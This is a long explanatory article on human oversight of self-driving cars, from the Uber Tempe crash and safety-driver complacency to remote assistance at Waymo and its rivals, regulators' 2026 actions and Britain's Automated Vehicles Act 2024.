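The radar detected Herzberg at 350 feet. A driver who saw her then and reacted in 1.5 seconds would have stopped with 183 feet to spare, but the car was finishing a curve, and the NTSB noted that drivers on a curve usually look along their own lane. A fairer starting point is 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg had just stepped into the lane beside the car's. She was then 243 feet away, so a driver with the same reaction time would have stopped with 76 feet to spare.

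On these figures, a driver could have waited up to 2.7 seconds after the road straightened before braking and still stopped in time. The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds. It appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 3.9 seconds remaining. That is too strict, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. An alert driver would have braked within either limit. Slowing down without stopping might also have been enough, since it would have given Herzberg time to walk clear.

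Whether an attentive operator could have avoided the crash depends on how early a person could have seen Herzberg. In a police test four days later, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, but that officer knew what to look for. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, too late to stop. However, investigators who visited the street at the same hour found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video, which supports the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

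The calculation also assumes that Vasquez was driving, but she was supervising the car. Unlike a driver, who would brake on seeing someone in the road, a supervisor has to consider whether the car has also detected the person and is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Waiting one second to see whether the car would brake would have used up most of the 1.2 seconds that an alert driver had to spare.

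### The safeguards that Uber removed

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that could log events in one or two taps. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

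The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road. It also left no one else in the car who could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory system for detecting and braking for pedestrians to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

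Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Without a driver's help, its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that an ordinary XC90 either missed it or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber solved the technical obstacles by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. It could have done this before testing at 45 mph.

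Each of Uber's self-driving cars had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. In these occasional checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she received a performance award in late 2017. According to Streetsblog, Uber later admitted that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task would be.

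### How well people supervise automation

Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no activity.

Her behaviour was extreme, but the NTSB considered it a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to a machine because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The research the NTSB reviewed suggests that people become worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so improving the software can make the supervisor less reliable.

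Attention also fades within a single drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people in a simulator to watch for hazards while the car drove itself for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they missed more hazards and responded more slowly to those they noticed. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the crash happened.

Much more research measures how quickly people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times, nearly all from simulators. It cites averages as short as 0.87 seconds, for braking at an obvious red stop sign, and as long as 19.8 seconds, when the car gave people a 60-second countdown. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised, and when the warning used sound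 or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research, gives 2.72 seconds as the mean across studies. If Vasquez had taken that long after the road straightened, the car would have needed 246 feet to stop, three feet more than it had. This is only an illustration, because many of the participants did not have to watch the road, whereas Uber told Vasquez to keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. But it shows that a comfortable margin can disappear if a supervisor responds like an average participant in these experiments rather than an alert driver.

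Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers who combined the 129 studies, wrote in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that some people may take much longer than the mean to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They added that their analysis had measured how fast people took over, not how well.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of those, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2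 seconds after the system switched off.

This means that a person who has taken over is not yet safe, and that having a foot on the pedal is a poor definition of a successful takeover. It does not show that taking over made things worse, since the gap was already closing and brakes need time to work. The clips also exclude the most worrying drivers, those who never take over. They include no video of the driver, so they cannot show where people were looking beforehand.

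Cameras that track the driver's gaze are the obvious remedy. In 2017, the year before the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a camera that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If a chime had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last glance away from the road, the car would have been about 190 feet from Herzberg, barely enough room for an alert driver to stop.

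The reports to supervisors would probably have helped more. Vasquez looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, so a supervisor could have intervened long before she reached Herzberg. But a camera can only measure where someone's eyes are pointing, so it may miss an operator who is staring at the road and thinking about something else. Uber also went back to two people per car, limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat and cut its maximum test speed to 25 mph.

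### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was looking at her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor assessment of risks, poor oversight of operators and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it traced to the company's weak safety culture. Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement, and Arizona did not sufficiently oversee testing.

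Arizona required less of companies that kept a person in the car. Under an order the governor signed 17 days before the crash, a company testing an empty car had to declare in writing that the car could bring itself to a safe stop, while a company with an operator on board had to submit nothing. The state was in effect relying on operators like Vasquez without checking how Uber trained or supervised them. When the NTSB published its report twenty months after the crash, Arizona had still not changed these requirements for other companies.

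Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company, Yavapai's county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

The case then returned to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported.

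### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what happened. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

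Uber designed the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic braking for pedestrians, removed the second operator and neglected its own recordings. Vasquez, the safety driver, controlled none of these decisions, but only she was convicted of a crime over the Arizona crash.

But she did have control over the car. Uber required her to watch the road, take over in an emergency, and keep her hands and foot ready to do so. Touching the brake or turning the wheel would have switched off the software immediately. She had completed three weeks of training and knew the rule against phones. The stopping calculation suggests she would have had enough time to stop if she had been watching.

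Complacency explains only part of the safety driver's behaviour. She had already put her phone in the console when the show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Her attention did not simply drift during a long, dull drive, although dozens of uneventful laps may have persuaded her that the phone was harmless.

Having been only the nearest human is therefore not a full defence for Vasquez. Elish's idea would much better fit a conscientious operator who reacted too late. In Vasquez's case, it mainly explains why responsibility should not stop at her conviction. Uber could have foreseen the risk of a reckless operator because it had already caught 18 people using phones, and only Uber could add another safeguard. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, made a similar point when he called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

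### Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez was guilty and could not assign her a percentage of the blame. In a separate case, a civil jury in Florida divided the blame by percentage between a driver and a carmaker.

In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in his Model S in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had both been standing beside the SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026).

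Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee. Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

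McGee and Vasquez both looked away because of a phone while software was steering. But McGee was a customer, whereas Vasquez was a trained employee whose only job was to supervise, which makes her inattention harder to excuse. Uber also had more responsibility for her than a carmaker has for a customer, because it chose her hours, her duties and whether anyone sat beside her. No jury divided the blame in Tempe, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks.

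The judge in Miami upheld the Tesla verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that punishing Tesla made no sense when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. But a driver's larger share of the fault does not show that the company behaved well, just as Vasquez's use of her phone does not excuse Uber's poor oversight.

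The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. If the court reduces only the punitive damages, the jury's division of fault will stand.

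## Remote staff behind driverless taxis and trucks

Uber's test car in Tempe depended on one person watching it constantly. Companies that now run taxis with an empty driver's seat have moved their staff to control rooms, where most of them wait for a car to send a request. Waymo, the largest of these companies in the United States, grew out of Google's driverless-car project and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. It provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026).

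Remote assistance suits human attention better than safety driving does, because nobody has to watch a nearly faultless car for hours. But a remote assistant has not seen what led up to the problem, and Bainbridge warned that people need time to understand what a process is doing before they can act on it. The car's software also has to recognise that it needs help, and an assistant has to be free to respond.

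### How a car gets help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses the example of roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. McNamara (2026), in Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey, explained how the company assigns and answers requests. Put together, the two accounts give this sequence:

1. The software cannot settle what the cones mean and sends a question, such as which lane they close. It may send one even when it could safely carry on.
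2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who has qualified for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, picks a lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The software checks the advice against what the sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
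6. The agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

A Waymo car does all the driving itself, even when it sends a question to a remote agent, and its software resolves most questions before the agent answers. When agents do answer, they take seconds on average. If the car still cannot proceed, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

Waymo emphasizes that its cars can reject advice from remote agents. In one of its videos, an agent suggests a path and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter it. But this ability did not prevent an agent's error from affecting a car in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped on 12 January for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent the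 question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and no crash occurred.

The car had behaved correctly until it received the remote agent's answer. It can reject a proposed path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much weaker grounds for rejecting the answer to a question that its software could not settle alone. Letting the car reject advice therefore protects people better against collisions than against an agent's misreading of a scene.

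Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes Waymo's statement that a car in autonomous mode is always responsible for its own driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argued that a car is not really in autonomous mode when it contacts a person for help. Under SAE International's definitions he is wrong, because giving advice is not driving. But the agent's answer in Austin determined whether the car broke the law, so explaining that incident only by the car's software would leave out the decisive mistake.

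### Aurora's trucks and Tesla's taxis

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has ruled out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, said that its staff can give information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Interiano also presented this as a defence against hackers, because there is no remote steering function for them to use.

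Tesla, which has run a taxi service in Austin since June 2025, does allow remote driving as a last resort. Its staff first try other remedies, such as changing the route, rebooting the system or nudging the car a short distance. If these fail, a staff member can take control once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In Tesla's reply to Markey, Steakley (2026) said this avoids waiting for a police officer or Tesla employee to come and move the car.

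Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that a local police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it away when it got in the way during a shooting in Austin. An officer could not have done this with the purpose-built taxi made by Zoox, an Amazon company, because it has no steering wheel.

A drawback of remote driving is that it needs a fast and reliable link. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels 4.4 feet in that time, and Tesla's speed cap keeps the distance small. At 65 mph, the distance would be 29 feet, so Aurora's refusal makes sense for a loaded truck on a freeway. Waymo has a limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

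### Markey's questions to seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. He asked how often staff helped, where they worked, whether they held driving licences, how long signals took to reach them, and how the companies dealt with fatigue, drinking and hacking. He also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote help had played a part. The table combines the companies' letters with later answers from his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

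| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with disabilities | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 | No |
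| Tesla | Texas and California | US, for at least three years | Not given | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 at worst | No |

Waymo was the only company with staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considered this an unnecessary risk, because foreign agents have not passed an American driving test and are further from the cars. Waymo replied that it teaches them local road rules and that a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex emergencies. The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. This is only one case, but it shows that agents in the United States can make mistakes too.

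The finding on delay is less worrying than it looks for most of these companies, because working from the Philippines adds a tenth of a second to the several seconds an agent takes to look and answer, and the car handles any emergency braking itself. Markey's office acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Delay matters most when a person is steering remotely, and Tesla, the company that allows this, gave no figure for its delay.

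All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo called the information a trade secret. May Mobility said the numbers could be misleading because companies measure them differently. Motional gave partial data, reporting that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether Motional's cars now need help more or less often. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of agents to vehicles, in a letter that contains both numbers needed to calculate it.

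Markey argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. The frequency of help would not be a sufficient test, because a car that sends many unnecessary questions may be safer than one that sends too few.

Whether a company has enough remote staff is a safety question, and nobody can answer it without knowing how often the company's cars need them. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate. He granted that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

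### How many cars one person can help

Researchers at Brigham Young University devised a simple formula for fan-out:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a vehicle runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a person can help nine others in the meantime, which makes ten in all. The formula assumes that the vehicles take turns perfectly. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, corrected it by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting:

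fan-out = time alone ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one, needs a moment to understand the scene, or has not noticed that it needs help. In a 2008 simulation, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including these waits cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from the person failing to notice that a drone needed help. Waymo's cars avoid some of this delay by requesting help themselves, but only when their software detects the problem.

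Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), or one agent for every 43 cars. Since the company keeps its request rate secret, the rates in this example are assumptions:

- Assume that each car sends one request an hour and that each request takes an agent 40 seconds.
- The cars then create 3,000 × 40 = 120,000 seconds of work an hour. An agent can do 3,600 seconds of work in that time, so about 33 agents are busy.
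- The fan-out formula gives the same answer. Each car runs alone for 3,560 seconds, so one agent can help 3,560 ÷ 40 + 1 = 90 cars, and 3,000 cars need 33 agents.
- If each request also involves 20 seconds of waiting, Cummings's version gives 60 cars per agent, and the fleet needs 50 agents.
- If requests triple, and nobody waits at first, the fleet needs 100 agents and has 70.

In the last case the queue initially grows by 45 requests a minute, but it would eventually stop growing because waiting cars send no new requests. Seventy agents could serve each car once every 28.6 minutes. If every car stopped until it got its answer, it would drive for only 19.3 of those minutes and stand still for about nine, so nearly a third of the fleet would be stationary at any moment.

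The assumed rate is plausible but may be too high. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, so one request per car per hour means one every eight miles. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, said in 2023 that its cars requested help every four to five miles, and its chief executive said they received help 2% to 4% of the time. If Waymo's cars had received help for the same share of the time, Waymo would have needed 60 to 120 agents. McNamara said that Waymo's requests per mile have fallen over time and that a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Also, not every car is on the road at once. But some of the 70 agents deal with collisions and may not be free for ordinary questions.

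### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at its peak (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city and suspended service that evening, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog and slow answers. As in the staffing example, a fleet can have plenty of spare staff on an ordinary day but too few when one event affects a thousand cars at once.

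However, the numbers are not quite consistent. Suppose that Waymo had 3,000 cars and 70 agents that day, and that the 2,000 cars elsewhere kept 22 agents busy. At 40 seconds per request, the other 48 agents could answer about 4,300 requests an hour. Even if each of the 7,000 signals had produced a request, those agents could have answered them all in less than an hour and forty minutes. So either the requests arrived in a very short burst, or each took far longer than usual, or fewer than 48 agents were qualified to answer them.

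Requests probably took longer, because the power cut also disrupted mobile networks and stopped cars blocked one another. Adding agents does not help when they cannot connect to a car. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. The fan-out formula also treats each car separately.

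According to an account of a city hearing from the county transport authority, SFCTA, at least three Waymos also hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also slowed its answers on the phone line for emergency crews. City officials and the company agreed that they relied too much on those crews to move disabled cars.

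Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That is mostly fair, since Waymo could have parked the fleet sooner. But the software produced the unnecessary questions, and changing it is cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra people on duty. Waymo eventually told its cars to park and brought them back in waves. It then began updating the software to account for regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

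### The Cruise crash

The power cut overwhelmed people trying to help. In an earlier crash in San Francisco, a car acted before anyone could help, and the company then failed to tell regulators plainly what had happened.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

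Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond by clearing the lane, which is sensible after a minor bump. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that someone was under the car.

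The taxi made the move without approval from remote staff. It then sent them a short video of the collision that left out the dragging, and they recorded a minor collision. They could hardly have prevented the injury in the seconds available, but because they had recorded the collision as minor, the company's first account was badly wrong.

Cruise's own conduct is harder to excuse. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met the next day with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video but had connection trouble, and never said aloud that the car had dragged her. The DMV said it had not seen the part of the video showing the dragging, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete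 crash reports and admitted in a criminal case to submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

One remedy would be to keep a car still after a collision until a person has looked at the cameras, but this could block streets, and firefighters had complained for months about driverless cars doing that. According to McNamara, Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. This is safe only if the software can tell that nobody is under the car.

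In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost at once. According to NTSB investigators, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Nusca reported these figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo also says its cars have been in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

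Waymo's researchers compare its taxis' crashes per million miles with the police-reported crash rate of human drivers in the same areas. They adjust that rate to match the places where the taxis drive most. They also raise it to account for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which is reasonable but makes the taxis look better.

The evidence is weaker because Waymo calculates the headline figures itself and its employees wrote the main peer-reviewed study, which covered 56.7 million miles and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Claims depend on who was at fault, so they are a useful check on crash counts, though Waymo employees co-wrote that study too. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo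 from driving on freeways* (2026) did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but it did not compare the cars with human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is strong despite this. Modest errors in the benchmark could not explain an advantage of 82% over 270 million miles. There is much less evidence on deaths. In the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car.

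The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the taxis could beat it and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Most of the miles come from city streets, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. The figures cover cars supported by remote staff, so they cannot show how safe the cars would be with fewer staff or none.

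Crash rates also leave out some of the failures that matter most here. The Waymos that delayed an ambulance in San Francisco and passed a school bus in Austin did not crash. A company can therefore have an excellent injury record and still create risks that do not appear in its preferred statistics.

### What regulators did in 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation of Waymos passing school buses, and that December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The wrong answer from Michigan came a month later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another case in Austin on 25 March. The NTSB plans to issue recommendations. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA began examining how Waymo's cars behave near schools and after an impact, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's new Cybercab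 a day after the car launched in Austin.

California took the strongest action by blocking Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. It resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's (2026) *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

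On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended freeway rides in other states too, and stressed that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions.

Remote assistance is a poor safeguard against this kind of mistake. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars, and software that misidentifies a closed road as open is unlikely to send them a question. Three cars entering the same closure also shows how an error can be repeated across a fleet, since cars with the same software are likely to make the same decision where human drivers might have differed.

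As of March 2026 no US federal standards governed remote staff, according to Markey's office. Britain and Germany have national laws that set duties for the operators of driverless vehicles. The most detailed new US rules come from California, whose DMV adopted them on 28 April. Staff of the California State Assembly (2026) called them the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The rules also allow heavy driverless trucks, which the state had previously excluded.

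California's rules separate remote drivers from remote assistants. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that both need training, but only remote drivers need a special permit. Assistants need a valid driving licence. An earlier draft would have required permits for both. The lighter treatment of assistants makes sense if they only offer advice, though the Austin case shows that an assistant's one-word answer can lead a car to break the law.

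Several provisions respond to problems like those in San Francisco. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, and officials can order cars out of an area. The deadline is in effect a staffing rule, because companies need enough staff to meet it on busy days, when the calls matter most. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reported.

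Since 1 July, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Companies must also report vehicles that become immobilised, so the DMV will be able to count cars that got stuck, but not the far more numerous requests that remote staff resolved in a few seconds.

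## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and who answers for a driverless car

California's new rules let police send a company a notice when its driverless car appears to break a traffic law. Britain has changed the more basic law on who is responsible for the driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, allows the government to authorise cars that can drive themselves. While an authorised car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat mostly is not.

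Parliament passed the Act in May 2024 but left most of the detail to later regulations. The authorisation scheme was still not in force at the end of May 2026, so the government could not yet authorise any car.

### The self-driving test

A car passes the Act's self-driving test if its designers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously under the Act only if equipment controls its movement and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road should fail, as Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* pointed out. This puts the legal threshold for self-driving between SAE International's Levels 2 and 3.

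Under the Act, a car drives "safely" if it drives to an "acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if it has an "acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles for applying these standards. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads are safer with these cars than without them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement before the government can authorise any cars.

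It is hard to measure whether a fleet meets the standard. British courts already judge motorists against a competent and careful driver, but they consider what that driver would have done in a particular situation. A regulator approving a fleet needs crash rates, and nobody keeps separate statistics for careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers injure people 40% as often per mile as drivers in general. A car that halved the general rate would make the roads safer but still miss the standard. Waymo's crash figures don't show whether its cars would meet the standard, because they compare the cars with all human drivers.

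Some vagueness was probably unavoidable, since no single number would suit both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. The Act is precise on one point, which is that a single traffic infraction by an authorised car gives the government grounds to suspend or withdraw its authorisation, even if the car's overall record is good.

### Three roles in place of a driver

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed the Act's new roles in a four-year review of the law on automated vehicles. Traffic law had been written for cars with drivers, who were punished for their mistakes. The commissions thought it unfair to blame people for a car's mistake after telling them they need not watch the road, and they knew from research that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines. They also wanted regulators to learn from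 failures, as aviation regulators do, rather than look for an individual to convict.

The first role is the authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer that puts the car forward for authorisation. It must ensure the car continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be competent, reputable and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, explains that the company needs enough money to keep updating the software throughout the car's life.

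A user-in-charge is someone in the car who could take control but is not doing so while it drives itself. PACTS (2024), a council that advises Parliament on road safety, summarised the job as looking after everything except the driving, including keeping the car roadworthy and resuming control when the car signals for it. The user must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they need to take over, but may not use a phone.

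Some cars will not need anyone on board who can drive, so they may travel empty or with only passengers. A licensed operator must oversee each of these journeys, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. One company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator.

### A red light and an injured cyclist

Suppose a car runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The table shows who would answer for it once the Act is fully in force.

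| | Driver assistance | Self-driving with a user-in-charge | Self-driving with no user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for the driving | The driver | Normally nobody | Normally nobody |
| Penalties for the car's infraction | None under the Act | The self-driving entity | The self-driving entity, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause |
| Who pays the cyclist | The driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault | The car's insurer, without proof of fault | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
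| Who investigates | The police | The transport secretary must; police and safety inspectors may | The transport secretary must; police and safety inspectors may |
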